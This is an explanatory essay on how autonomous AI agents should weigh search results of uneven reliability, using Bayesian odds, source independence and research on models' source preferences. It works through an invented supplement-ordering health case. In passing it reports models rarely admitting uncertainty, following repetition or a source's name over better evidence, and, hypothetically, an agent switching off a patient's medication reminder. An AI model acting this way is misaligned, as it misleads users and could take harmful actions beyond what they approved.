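# How autonomous agents should weigh retrieved evidence of uneven quality before acting

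## From a search result to an action

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses its own steps, calls tools such as web search, and can change things in the world. Agents often search before they act, and one search can return sources that deserve very different amounts of trust, such as a clinical guideline, a trial with forty participants, an experiment on mice, a shop's product page and three articles that copy one another. A person using a chatbot can open the links and weigh the sources, but an agent that goes on to place an order or edit a record has to weigh them itself, and there may be no other check.

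Other fields have long studied parts of this problem. Probability theory gives a rule for how far a report should move a belief, and decision theory addresses how strong a belief must be to justify an act. Medicine has spent decades grading research, now mostly with GRADE, a system for rating how certain a body of evidence is. Many treatments have looked good in animals or in small trials and then failed in patients. Most of this work assumes a human reader with time to read the studies.

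### What agents do and what they retrieve

The word "agent" has no standard definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compare two companies' definitions. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that a language model directs its own process and tool use. The definition above keeps the self-direction and adds the power to change things, because an agent with that power can do harm when it acts on bad evidence.

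Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent that plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs a person's input. In the company's example, an agent is filing receipts from a business trip when the expense system flags a hotel charge as above the nightly cap. The agent asks whether it may fetch the expense policy before trying again, then uses what it finds there directly in its next step. Retrieved text becomes an input to the agent's plan, whether or not a person ever sees it.

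A consequential action is a step that changes something outside the agent, such as filing a claim, making a purchase, sending a message or editing a record. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorts agents' tools into three kinds: perception tools fetch data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools modify something outside the agent, such as by sending an email or transferring money. Stein catalogued 177,436 public agent tools and found that action tools' share of total use rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. These shares are based on downloads, which do not show whether an agent ever called the tool. Most action tools served medium-stakes work such as editing files, though the exceptions included tools for financial transactions.

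Two agents that search the web with the same question may start from quite different evidence. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. When it searched, DeepSeek received about 14 pages per user prompt on average, compared with 17 for Claude, 41 for Grok and 43 for ChatGPT. Ten websites supplied 21% of the results from ChatGPT's searches and 32% of those from Grok's. Reddit and YouTube dominated on both platforms but never appeared in Claude's results. DeepSeek's results leaned on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media and shopping site that the other systems' searches never returned.

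The systems cited between 1.8% (Grok) and 34% (DeepSeek) of the pages they retrieved. Amani and colleagues also split the answers into single claims and had language models check each claim against the pages, a method that agreed with human annotators 93% of the time. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims rested on pages that the system had retrieved but not cited, and more than 15% had no support in any retrieved page. A reader who opens every cited link therefore sees only part of what went into the answer.

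Searching does not reliably make answers more accurate, either. The same researchers gave 1,000 prompts to four models. For the prompts on which each model chose to search, they compared its answers with search on and off. With search on, factual accuracy, on a scale up to 5, rose from 2.81 to 3.50 for GPT-5.3 but fell from 3.41 to 3.29 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which searched on 825 of the 1,000 prompts.

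### When nobody reads the evidence

A person who reads a wrong answer can reject it before it does harm. When an agent takes a consequential action based on that answer, nobody has that chance unless someone is given an opportunity to intervene. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives partial evidence of how often people are involved. It covers 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents, of which 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications, nearly half the calls came from software engineering, and the sample includes no other company's traffic. Human involvement was also less common on complex tasks, at 67% of calls on the most complex compared with 87% on the simplest.

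In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, newer users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, which Anthropic reads as a move from approving each step to watching the work. That reading is plausible for code, where a mistake tends to show up as a failed test, but it carries over poorly to evidence, because no visible error appears when an agent relies on a weak study.

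Approving an action is different from reviewing the reasons for it. ChatGPT Wallet, which lets agents pay for things, requires a security check for every purchase, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). In *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, Steele (2026) writes that the user reviews the items, learns the total, picks a card and confirms with a face or fingerprint scan. This is a good safeguard against theft and ordering the wrong size, but a buyer can complete every step without learning why the agent chose the product. Anthropic also concedes that when a task needs dozens of approvals, users sometimes tune out the prompts.

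Health care is moving the same way. Utah residents can renew prescriptions through Doctronic, an AI chatbot that asks about their medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that doctors still reviewed every order, but that the company expected to move to full automation soon. In November Amazon extended its health agents so that they can manage routine patient calls by themselves, including prescription requests, as Kayser (2026) reports in *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do*. Neither service decides from a web search whether a treatment works, but an agent with a search tool, a shopping account and access to someone's reminders could.

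### The supplement case

The following case and its numbers are invented. A 74-year-old woman takes a prescribed tablet every morning for high blood pressure. Her health assistant, an agent, is allowed to order products for her and change the reminders on her phone, including the one for the tablet. A friend has recommended a plant extract, and she asks the assistant to look into it and do whatever makes sense. The assistant finds four documents.

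| Document | What lies behind it | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's blog | No research of its own; a link to the small trial | The extract lowers blood pressure and makes tablets unnecessary |
| Mouse study | 30 mice, at a far higher dose for their weight than the capsules give | Blood pressure fell by a fifth |
| Small randomised trial | 48 adults, average age 58, for eight weeks | 5 points lower than with a dummy pill; plausible range from 2 points higher to 12 lower |
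| Systematic review | 11 trials with 900 adults aged 18 to 45 | 4 points lower than with a dummy pill; plausible range 2 to 6 lower |

The points are millimetres of mercury, the usual unit of blood pressure. Nobody in the trial or the review was taking prescribed blood pressure medication, and the researchers didn't ask anyone to stop taking it.

A randomised trial is a study that assigns people to a treatment or a comparison by chance. People who choose to take a supplement may also exercise more or eat better, so if we simply compared them with everyone else, we could mistake the effects of those habits for effects of the supplement. Random assignment tends to even out such differences between the groups, though in a group of 24 they may not even out very well. A systematic review is a study that finds, appraises and summarises all the research on one question by a stated method. Following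 that method stops reviewers from picking the studies they like, but it doesn't improve the quality of the studies they find.

The assistant could respond to the same documents in two ways. It could order a month's supply of the extract for $25, which the woman can send back. Or it could place the order and also switch off the reminder for her tablet, reasoning that she no longer needs it.

### Four questions

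*Is the source reliable?* A source is reliable to the extent that what it says depends on what is true. The seller would praise the extract whether or not it worked, so the agent should give that praise little weight. Models do not always discount such pages. In *Attacks by Content*, Schlichtkrull (2025) gave 19 language models 60 fictional documents whose false or misleading content could do harm without a hidden command, and asked whether each belonged in a summary for the user. On average, the models accepted 75% of the health documents and 98% of those promoting useless products. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected all ten health documents but accepted nine of the ten for useless products. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the test covered only what they would include in a summary, not what they would buy.

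If a careful journal published the small trial and reported it accurately, the agent can trust that 48 people took part and that the groups differed by 5 points. It still cannot conclude that the extract works, because the plausible range of effects includes zero.

If all 11 trials in the systematic review were well run and the reviewers missed none, the extract very probably lowers blood pressure in adults under 46 who take no drug for it. But the woman is 74 and takes a tablet for hers. The tablet may already do what the extract does, leaving nothing to add, or the two together may lower her pressure too far. The trials leave both possibilities open because they didn't study people like her.

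*Does it apply here?* Suppose a fifth document reports a well-run trial in women in their seventies with the same condition, comparing the extract alone with the tablet she takes. The trial closely matches her case, and the agent estimates a 0.8 probability that the extract would control her blood pressure as well as the tablet does. There is still a one-in-five chance that she would go without proper treatment if she switched, and she probably wouldn't notice, because high blood pressure usually causes no symptoms.

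*Is it enough for this action?* If the extract is safe to take alongside the tablet, a probability of 0.8 is ample for ordering a $25 bottle that she can return. It is not enough for switching off the reminder, because a mistake there could cause a stroke. The action threshold is the probability above which acting has a better expected result than not acting, and it is much higher for the reminder than for the order. An agent that has rightly decided to buy the extract therefore still has to decide separately what to do about the tablet.

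A "no" can also mislead. The seller's blog is unreliable as testimony, but it links to a real trial that an agent would miss if it discarded the page unread.

### Odds and updating

The probability of 0.8 above is a degree of belief, a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly to expect a claim to be true given the available information. The extract either works for this woman or does not, and the 0.8 describes the agent's uncertainty about which. We can check these probabilities across many claims. An agent is well calibrated if about 70% of the claims it gives a probability of 0.7 turn out to be true, and likewise for every other probability.

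Odds express a probability as the ratio of the probability that a claim is true to the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.2 gives a ratio of 0.2 to 0.8, or odds of 1 to 4. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two converts the odds back to a probability.

Odds are convenient because they make learning from a report a single multiplication. The likelihood ratio of a report is how much more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability that governs updating, then takes this form:

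odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 0.2 that the extract lowers blood pressure in adults like those in the small trial, and judges that a favourable result from such a trial is four times as likely if the extract works as if it does not. The starting odds are 1 to 4, and multiplying them by 4 gives even odds, or a probability of 0.5. Counting cases gives the same answer. Suppose 20 of 100 supplements work, and small trials come out favourable for 80% of those that work and 20% of those that do not. Then 16 supplements that work and 16 that do not will have favourable trials, so a supplement with a favourable trial has an even chance of working.

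The agent's starting probability matters as much as the report. If the agent had started at 0.02, perhaps because very few plant extracts do anything, the same trial would have raised the probability only to about 0.075. A favourable report can also be almost uninformative. If sellers praise 95% of the supplements that work and 90% of those that don't, the blog's likelihood ratio is about 1.06, which raises a probability of 0.2 only to 0.21.

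Each of these numbers applies to one claim. The 0.5 is for the claim that the extract lowers blood pressure in people like those in the trial. The claim that it can replace a 74-year-old's tablet needs its own starting point and likelihood ratios. The small trial's ratio for that claim is close to 1 because nobody in the trial stopped taking a drug.

The multiplication can also go wrong when reports overlap. The blog repeats the small trial's result, so an agent that multiplied by 4 for the trial and by 4 again for the blog would count the same 48 people twice and reach odds of 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8.

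## Source reliability and independence

An agent needs a likelihood ratio for each report, and some idea of which reports drew on one another, before it can multiply the ratios. Search results include neither, so the agent has to estimate both.

### What makes a source reliable

A report's likelihood ratio measures how reliable its source is about that claim. Suppose a generous reviewer recommends 90% of the supplements that work and 90% of those that don't, while a strict reviewer recommends 40% of those that work and 5% of those that don't. A recommendation from the generous reviewer has a ratio of 1. One from the strict reviewer has a ratio of 8, even though the strict reviewer doesn't recommend most of the supplements that work.

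*Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources* (Haenni and Hartmann, 2005) shows that a report with a likelihood ratio of 1 does not change the probability of the claim it supports. Praise from a seller who would praise any product is therefore no evidence that the product is good, even when fifty such sellers repeat it.

The same seller can still be informative in other reports. The sellers in the earlier example praised 95% of the supplements that work and 90% of those that don't, so they didn't praise 5% and 10% respectively. A seller's admission that a product disappoints therefore has a ratio of 0.5, which lowers a 0.2 probability that the product works to 0.11. The seller is probably also right about how many capsules are in the bottle. An agent that keeps one trust score per website will miss these differences.

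A page's relevance to a query and its fluency are easy to mistake for reliability. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, point out that standard retrieval systems rank documents by relevance alone, so anyone can write a false page that ranks highly by closely matching a likely question. In their experiments, the same language model wrote the false documents and paraphrased the true ones, so fluency was no guide to which were true.

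Authority is a better clue, since a respected outlet may check more before it publishes, but people overrate it. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, Ge, Wu and colleagues had annotators rate the sources of web pages that contradicted each other. The annotators rated 95.8% of mainstream news sources as credible or neutral, but they also trusted 69.8% of the misleading sources that Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that assesses news outlets, had flagged as unreliable. Popularity can mislead too, because a false claim can attract as many links as a true one. Each of these features is evidence only to the extent that a page making a false claim is less likely to have it than a page making a true one.

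### A witness who might be guessing

An agent often knows almost nothing about a source. Bovens and Hartmann give a simple model of this situation in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* and in their book *Bayesian Epistemology*. With probability r, the source says "yes" exactly when the claim is true. Otherwise it guesses, saying "yes" with probability a whether or not the claim is true.

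If the claim is true, a "yes" can come from a witness who tracks the truth or from a lucky guess, so its probability is r + (1 − r)a. If the claim is false, only a guess can produce a "yes", with probability (1 − r)a. The likelihood ratio is therefore

(r + (1 − r)a) / ((1 − r)a)

When r and a are both 0.5, the ratio is 0.75 divided by 0.25, or 3. It falls to 2.1 if a guessing witness says "yes" 90% of the time and rises to 11 if they say it only 10% of the time, so a "yes" is stronger evidence when it comes from someone who rarely says it. The seller's r is 0, which makes the ratio 1 for any value of a.

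A report is also evidence about the witness's reliability. Suppose 100 witnesses each report on a different claim, and 20 of the claims are true. Half the witnesses always answer correctly and half guess, and each half reports on 10 of the true claims. The reliable witnesses say "yes" 10 times. The guessers say "yes" 25 times and are right in 5 of those cases. Of these 35 "yes" reports, 15 are true and 10 come from reliable witnesses. After hearing a "yes", the agent should raise its probability for the claim from 0.2 to 15/35, or 0.43, and lower its probability that the witness is reliable from 0.5 to 10/35, or 0.29.

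Trust falls here because a reliable witness would say "yes" only 20% of the time, while a guesser would say it 50% of the time. In general, trust falls whenever the claim's starting probability is below a, the guesser's rate of saying "yes". For a claim that starts at 0.02, the same "yes" raises belief to only 0.06 and cuts trust to 0.04. An agent that finds an unknown website announcing a herbal cure for high blood pressure should therefore believe in the cure slightly more and trust the website much less.

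Real sources don't choose their reports at random, but Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, defend Bovens and Hartmann's model, which assumes that unreliable sources do, as a minimal picture of a source whose workings the listener cannot see. They are more critical of judging sources by how well their reports fit what the listener already believes. They simulated agents that received ten reports from one source and revised both their belief in the claim and their trust in the source after each report. Some agents used Bovens and Hartmann's model, and others used one by Erik Olsson that also allows for systematic liars. When the agents began with no information about whether the claim was true, both kinds ended up about as accurate as an agent that never changed its initial trust of about two-thirds.

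Neither kind could detect a consistent liar. An agent that begins with mild trust believes the first lie a little, then counts the next lie in the source's favour because it agrees with the first. Merdes and colleagues contrast this with checking a source's past reports against known outcomes, which is how we learn the reliability of a pregnancy test. A search agent can similarly test a website on questions whose answers it already knows from elsewhere. It should rely on surprise alone only when no such record exists.

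### When agreement counts

Two reports about a claim are independent if someone who already knew whether the claim was true would learn nothing about one report from reading the other. Independent reports still tend to agree because both depend on the truth, but they have no other reason to agree, such as a shared press release.

Suppose an agent gives the extract a probability of 0.2 and finds three favourable articles, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. If the articles are independent, the odds rise from 1:4 to 8:4, a probability of 0.67. If two of the articles copied the third, which the pages may not show, the agent has only one independent report, and the odds rise only to 2:4, a probability of 0.33.

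Many articles are only partly independent of earlier coverage. Suppose a magazine reprints another outlet's article half the time and otherwise investigates for itself. When it investigates, it praises 60% of the supplements that work and 30% of those that don't. Once the other outlet has praised the extract, the chance that the magazine will too is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 if the extract works and 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65 if it doesn't. The magazine's article then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.23, compared with 2 for a fully independent article. Repetition can even be substantial evidence if whoever repeats a claim checks it first and drops it if it fails.

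Two reports from the same witness are yet another case. The table's figures come from Bovens and Hartmann's model, with r and a both set to 0.5 and a starting probability of 0.2.

| Where the second "yes" comes from | Combined likelihood ratio | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|
| An independent witness | 9 | 0.69 |
| The same witness, judging afresh | 5 | 0.56 |
| A copy of the first report | 3 | 0.43 |

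The order of the top two rows can reverse. Bovens and Hartmann show that when r and a are both low, a second "yes" from the same source supports the claim more than one from a new source. With both at 0.1, the combined ratio is about 12 for two reports from one source and 4.5 for one report from each of two sources. A source that guesses would rarely say "yes" twice, so the repetition is strong evidence that it isn't guessing. This reasoning applies to a laboratory instrument that takes a new measurement each time, but not to a website that pastes one paragraph into two pages.

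A second favorable report from the same source can weaken the support for a claim. Bovens and Hartmann consider a source that reports on several predictions of one hypothesis. Suppose the source has only a 20% chance of being reliable and otherwise says "yes" 90% of the time, and each prediction has a 30% chance of coming true if the hypothesis is right and 10% if it is wrong. One "yes" is 1.05 times as likely if the hypothesis is right as if it is wrong, but two together are only 1.02 times as likely. The second "yes" makes it more likely that the source is unreliable, and that outweighs the little support it adds for the hypothesis.

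Agreement is most impressive when it is unlikely to have happened by chance. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter of Bovens and Hartmann's book, discusses cases in which several independent witnesses make an initially implausible report more believable than they would make a plausible one. If three strangers each pick the same face out of a hundred photographs, they probably weren't all guessing. But if they talked beforehand, their agreement is no longer surprising.

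### A belief that spread by citation

Scientific papers can repeat one another as web pages do. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced one example in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Many researchers believed that beta amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, is also produced in patients' muscle fibres and damages them. Greenberg collected 242 papers that discussed this claim and followed 675 citations between them, which formed 220,553 supportive chains from one paper to another.

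He then used the pattern of citations to calculate which papers had the most authority, much as many search engines do for web pages. All of the top ten supported the claim, but only four contained experimental data on it. Those four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. An agent that treated the ten papers as independent reports would have been relying on a single laboratory's work.

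Six papers reported results that weakened or refuted the claim, but they received only 6% of the citations to primary data. Three of them, from independent laboratories, examined 35 patients in total and found no affected muscle fibres in 28. The other seven patients each had five or fewer affected fibres, out of the thousands in a typical biopsy. Two more of the six came from the same laboratory as the four influential papers, so the bias seems to have been against the findings rather than the people who produced them.

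Much of the spread happened through review articles. Four reviews by one research group lay on 95% of the citation chains. Some statements also became more definite as later papers repeated them. One paper had suggested that the protein deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it for the unqualified claim that the deposits come first. Of 37 citations given in support of this idea about timing, nine led to papers that contained no statement about it.

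Greenberg did not test whether the claim was true, and a claim can be true even if its support comes from one laboratory. He also studied a single belief, chosen for its importance to patients, so we can't infer from his figures how common the pattern is. But they do show that the number of papers supporting a claim can be a very poor guide to the amount of evidence behind it. In a simulation, he had every author who cited supportive findings also cite the contrary ones, and five of the six neglected papers became authorities. An agent that searches for a claim in the words of its supporters will probably find the supportive papers and miss the contrary ones. It should follow citations back to the papers with data, count laboratories and groups of patients instead of papers, and search separately for contrary results.

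### How analysts and fact-checkers judge sources

Intelligence services use the Admiralty Code to grade a source and its information separately. Defence and security organisations have used the code since the 1940s, according to Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025). The *Admiralty Scale*, a version of the code for software, lists six grades for sources and six for information.

| Source | Information |
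|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

The separation lets an agent record that a bad source has passed on something true. The seller's blog might deserve an E, but its statement that a trial of the extract took place would deserve a 1 once the agent found the trial. The code also distinguishes an unknown source (F) from one with a bad record (E), whereas a single score near zero could mean either.

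However, an agent can't simply multiply the grades, because they are not likelihood ratios. A grade of "probably true" may already reflect the source's reliability, so multiplying by that reliability could count it twice. Fuller definitions of grade 1, "confirmed", require the confirming sources to be independent, but the short label leaves this out. An agent that relied on the label alone could upgrade a claim from "possibly true" to "confirmed" because it appeared in three shops that had copied one another.

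Professional fact-checkers assess a source by lateral reading, which means leaving a page to see what others know about it and its claims. *Development and Evaluation of Assistive AI Systems for Assessing News Trustworthiness* (Zhang, 2026) builds and tests AI systems that help readers do the same. This method fits the witness model, in which a page's own "About us" section is weak evidence about r or a because a dishonest publisher can write a convincing one too. For the seller's blog, an agent might search for who owns the site, who paid for the trial it links to, and whether anyone without a product to sell has reported the same result.

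Working out what to ask seems to be harder for AI than finding the answers. In a shared test in 2025, experts researched news articles and listed the questions a careful reader should investigate, weighted by importance. The strongest AI system covered only about a third of the weighted questions on average. Zhang concludes that retrieving documents is no longer the main bottleneck once a system has a useful question. Newer models may do better, but an agent could still run a long, competent search without asking who funded a study it relies on.

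### Estimating reliability from agreement

Investigating every website by hand would take too long, so Hwang and colleagues built RA-RAG (reliability-aware retrieval-augmented generation), which estimates reliability automatically. In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model uses retrieved documents to write its answer. RA-RAG keeps each source's documents separate and has the model answer a set of test questions from one source at a time. If a source has nothing relevant, the model should answer "I don't know".

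RA-RAG starts by giving every source one vote on each question, and the most common answer wins. It then scores each source by the share of its answers that matched the winners, leaving out "I don't know" responses. It converts each score w into a voting weight of Nw − 1, where N is the number of sources, so a source that matches only one time in N gets no weight. It votes again with the new weights, rescores the sources, and repeats until the weights settle. To answer a new question, it checks sources in order of reliability until it finds four with relevant information, then holds a weighted vote among them.

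One test question was when the eighth season of a television series would return. Two of six sources gave November 2018, one gave the correct answer, November 2017, and the other three had no answer. A simple majority vote chose 2018. RA-RAG had estimated the reliability of the two mistaken sources at 0.26 and 0.32 and that of the correct one at 0.89. The formula turns these estimates into weights of 0.56, 0.92 and 4.34, so the correct source outweighed the other two combined.

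Hwang and colleagues also tried a much harsher setting, in which seven of nine sources were right only 10% of the time and the other two were right 90% of the time. On a standard set of questions, RA-RAG answered 55.8% correctly, compared with 32.7% for a simple majority vote. A version given each source's true reliability did no better. With only one bad source among the nine, weighting sources by reliability made almost no difference.

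Two good sources can outweigh seven bad ones, even when the system has only agreement to go on, because the bad sources rarely give the same wrong answer. The researchers built each source independently and, whenever a source was to be wrong, picked its answer at random from nine false ones. When two good sources both answer a question, they agree about 81% of the time, mostly on the truth, while two bad sources agree only about 10% of the time.

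Sources on the web often share the same errors. Suppose the seven bad sources all copied the same answers, and every source answered every question. The seven would win each vote in the first round, so each would receive a perfect score of 1 and a weight of 8. The two good sources would match the winning answers about 10% of the time and receive weights of about −0.1. Further rounds would change nothing. RA-RAG would treat seven copies of one bad source as its most reliable sources, and a stronger language model would not help, because the voting causes the mistake.

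Hwang and colleagues tested their method on real sources by estimating the reliability of two politicians and one account on X, using Google News to check their claims. The estimates were close to the true shares of accurate claims: 0.175 against 0.165 for one politician, 0.539 against 0.606 for the other, and 0.660 against 0.738 for the account. But plenty of fact-checking was already available for these news claims, so the test does not settle whether the method works where there is less. The researchers acknowledge that it is hard to apply to specialised topics with few references to compare. A plant extract sold by dozens of shops and studied in a handful of trials is one such topic.

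The model that reads the sources can also make them appear to agree by answering from its own memory. When Llama 3, a small open model, received irrelevant documents, it still gave the correct answer 26% of the time and an unsupported one 23% of the time, instead of abstaining. Without a check, the correct answers would be credited to the documents even though they came from the model's memory. RA-RAG's filter, which compares each answer with the documents, cut both figures to between 4% and 5%. An agent that uses one model to summarise ten pages needs a similar check before it treats the ten summaries as separate evidence.

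Copied errors need a different remedy. An agent could group pages that share wording, data or an owner, and give each group one vote before estimating reliability. It could also use information from outside the vote, such as background on each publisher. Ge and colleagues gave language models such background, drawn from Media Bias/Fact Check or from a search into the publisher's record, and found that it improved the models' judgements of claims on which web pages conflicted. For the extract, grouping would count twenty shops repeating the 48-person trial as one report of it, with a likelihood ratio that depended on how the researchers ran the trial.

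## Which sources language models believe

Language models favour some sources over others even without being given a method for weighing evidence, and an agent built on one has the same preferences whenever it searches. Researchers usually measure these preferences by keeping a text the same and changing the name of its source, so any change in the model's answer must come from the name.

Favouring one publisher over another isn't necessarily a mistake. If two pages disagree and nothing else separates them, an agent should side with the publisher that makes fewer errors. The preference does harm when the favoured publisher is no more accurate than the others, or when its name outweighs better evidence in the text.

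### Invented facts from invented sources

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested models on invented people, places and organisations, so that no model could know the right answer from memory. Each of their 7,440 conflicts consisted of two tables that described the same thing but differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. They asked 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, which value was correct. They asked first without naming any sources and then with an invented source for each table, and measured the difference:

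preference = probability of answer A with sources − probability of answer A without sources

Suppose two tables give different birth dates for the same person, and a model gives one date a probability of 50% when neither table has a source. If that probability rises to 65% when the date comes from a government registry and the other from a social media user, the model's preference for the registry is 15 percentage points. Each pair appeared in both orders, because models also tend to favour an answer for its position.

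All 13 models preferred a table with a named source to one without. Overall, they ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The models also tended to prefer newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, but a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

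The experiment used invented facts, so it cannot show whether this ranking leads to more accurate answers. A registry is probably a better source than a stranger for a date of birth, but Schuster and colleagues don't endorse the ranking in general. They mention a 1951 experiment by Hovland and Weiss, in which Americans considered the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer a more credible source on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

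The ranking was also fragile. The researchers paired a claim from a government agency with a conflicting claim from social media users, and presented the users' claim in three ways.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, from two different users | 33.9 points |
| Two identical tables, from the same user | 30.0 points |
| One table, credited to two users | 6.2 points |

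In both arrangements with two tables, all 13 models switched to the social media claim. A copy of one user's table moved the models almost as much as a table from a second user. Crediting one table to two people, who might have checked the fact separately, hardly moved them. This is close to the reverse of what the theory of independence recommends. When the researchers told the models to assess the sources' credibility and disregard simple repetition, the effect shrank, but in most cases the original ranking did not return.

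The models also rarely declined to answer, and an agent that behaved this way would present guesses as findings. In another test, the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", which is the only sensible choice when two equally plausible tables disagree and neither has a source. Seven of the 13 models gave this option an average probability of 3% or less, and only one gave it more than 50%.

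Asking a model which sources it trusts is an unreliable way to predict its behaviour. Schuster and colleagues asked the models which of two sources was more credible and compared the answers with their earlier choices. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference pointed the same way as the choices but was significantly stronger, while in 38 it significantly contradicted them.

Training reduced the repetition effect more than instructions did. The researchers trained a copy of Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, to answer as the original would if nothing were repeated. The training penalised differences from those answers, with a weight of 0.8 for conflicts that included a repeated table and 0.2 for conflicts without repetition.

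Training a model on newspapers and private individuals, combined with a prompt about credibility, reduced the effect of repetition when the model was tested on government agencies and social media users. The reduction was 78% when an agency opposed a social media user and 79% when it opposed a table with no source. In the second case, the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the agency. The method preserves the model's original ranking of sources, including any mistakes. It also made the model distinguish less between two users in separate tables and two users credited on one table, so it might teach a model to undervalue real corroboration.

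All 13 models date from 2024 or early 2025 and are much weaker than those that now run agents. They also had to pick an answer without reasoning first. The habits found in these models are worth testing for in current ones, but the results are weak evidence of how common those habits are today.

### Familiar names and worse choices

Real publishers and shops have reputations that a model may have absorbed in training. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models by giving them pairs of texts with the same meaning but different named sources and asking which was better. The larger models had strong preferences and mostly agreed with one another.

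Some of these preferences were sensible. When the models recommended readings for a seminar, they chose a paper labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time if it was about health, but only 19% if it was about computer vision. Other preferences depended on wording that should not matter. Models often treated a source's age differently when the prompt gave its founding date instead of its age in years. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name, but only 53% under its X handle.

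Khan and colleagues also found that models' stated preferences matched their actual choices closely for some models and sources and poorly for others. For instance, GPT-4.1 Mini favoured accounts with fewer followers when asked directly but gave more weight to large followings when it chose between texts.

They then had models choose among real news articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets on 3,855 events. Swapping the outlets' names between articles noticeably changed which ones the models chose. Telling the models not to favour any source did little to reduce the preference, and sometimes strengthened it. The researchers had no measure of which article was most accurate, so the test doesn't show whether the names led to worse choices.

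*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring whether the choices were worse. The researchers gave 4,822 requests for products, hotels or research papers to 12 models with web search, including several from 2026 such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Another model, which could not see the sources, judged which of the user's requirements each result met. The researchers could then compare two results that differed by a single requirement when the agent chose exactly one of them.

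The agent chose the worse result 68% of the time (the median across models and kinds of request) when that result came from a source it favoured and the better one came from a source it disfavoured. When the sources were swapped, it chose the worse result only 2% of the time, and when it had no clear preference between the sources, it did so 19% of the time. In the supplement case, if the woman wants capsules that an independent laboratory has tested for purity, her assistant might buy an untested bottle from a shop it favours even though a less favoured shop sells a tested one.

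Results from different sites may meet the same requirements but differ in other ways, so Song and colleagues swapped the source names on pairs of such results. Models chose a product between 19 and 65 percentage points more often when it carried the name of the source they favoured. The effect was smaller for hotels and papers.

These preferences partly reflect quality, since models tend to favour sources whose items meet users' requirements. But a shop's general record is most useful before the agent has read the product page. Once the agent knows that one bottle meets a requirement and the other doesn't, the record adds little on that point, and an agent that still relies on the shop's name may ignore better evidence.

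Song and colleagues showed how training can create this habit. They trained three small models to pick the better of two products and attached one invented shop's name to the better product 80% of the time. The training rewarded only picking the better product, but the models then chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time when two products were equally good. When the name appeared on the better product half the time, the models developed no preference.

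Models rely more on such assumptions when information is missing. When neither page listed a price, some agents reasoned that a favoured shop usually sells cheaply. Adding the same acceptable price to both pages reduced the preference for the favoured shop in all five models tested, by between 3 and 28 points. Telling the models that the web address was unrelated to the price changed almost nothing. An agent choosing between two supplements would therefore do better to look up the missing fact than to remind itself to be impartial.

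### When a site's reputation helps

If reputable sites are more accurate on a topic, filtering by reputation should improve answers. Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026) tested this in *AuthorityBench* with five open-weight models. They first asked the models to rate the authority of web domains and compared the ratings with PageRank, which scores a page highly if other important pages link to it. The best model's ranking had a correlation of about 0.75 with PageRank, where 1 is a perfect match. This correlation measures how well a model recognises prominence, but prominence can rest on very little evidence, as it did in Greenberg's study of citations.

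The second test did measure accuracy. The researchers collected 120 yes/no questions on topics such as medicine and current affairs, each with ten web pages from both prominent and obscure sites. Given all ten pages, Qwen3 14B answered 58% of the questions correctly. When it used only the page whose web address it had rated most authoritative, its accuracy rose to 77%. Using only the page most relevant to the question lowered accuracy to 52%. All five models improved when they filtered by authority.

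Here, relying on the source's name did lead to the correct answer more often. However, the researchers chose topics on which obscure sites were likely to give plausible but wrong answers, so the test favours a filter based on prominence. Such a filter would be less useful for a specialised question that only an obscure site answers well. Yao and colleagues note that some official websites have low PageRank scores because few pages link to them.

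### Pages planted to mislead

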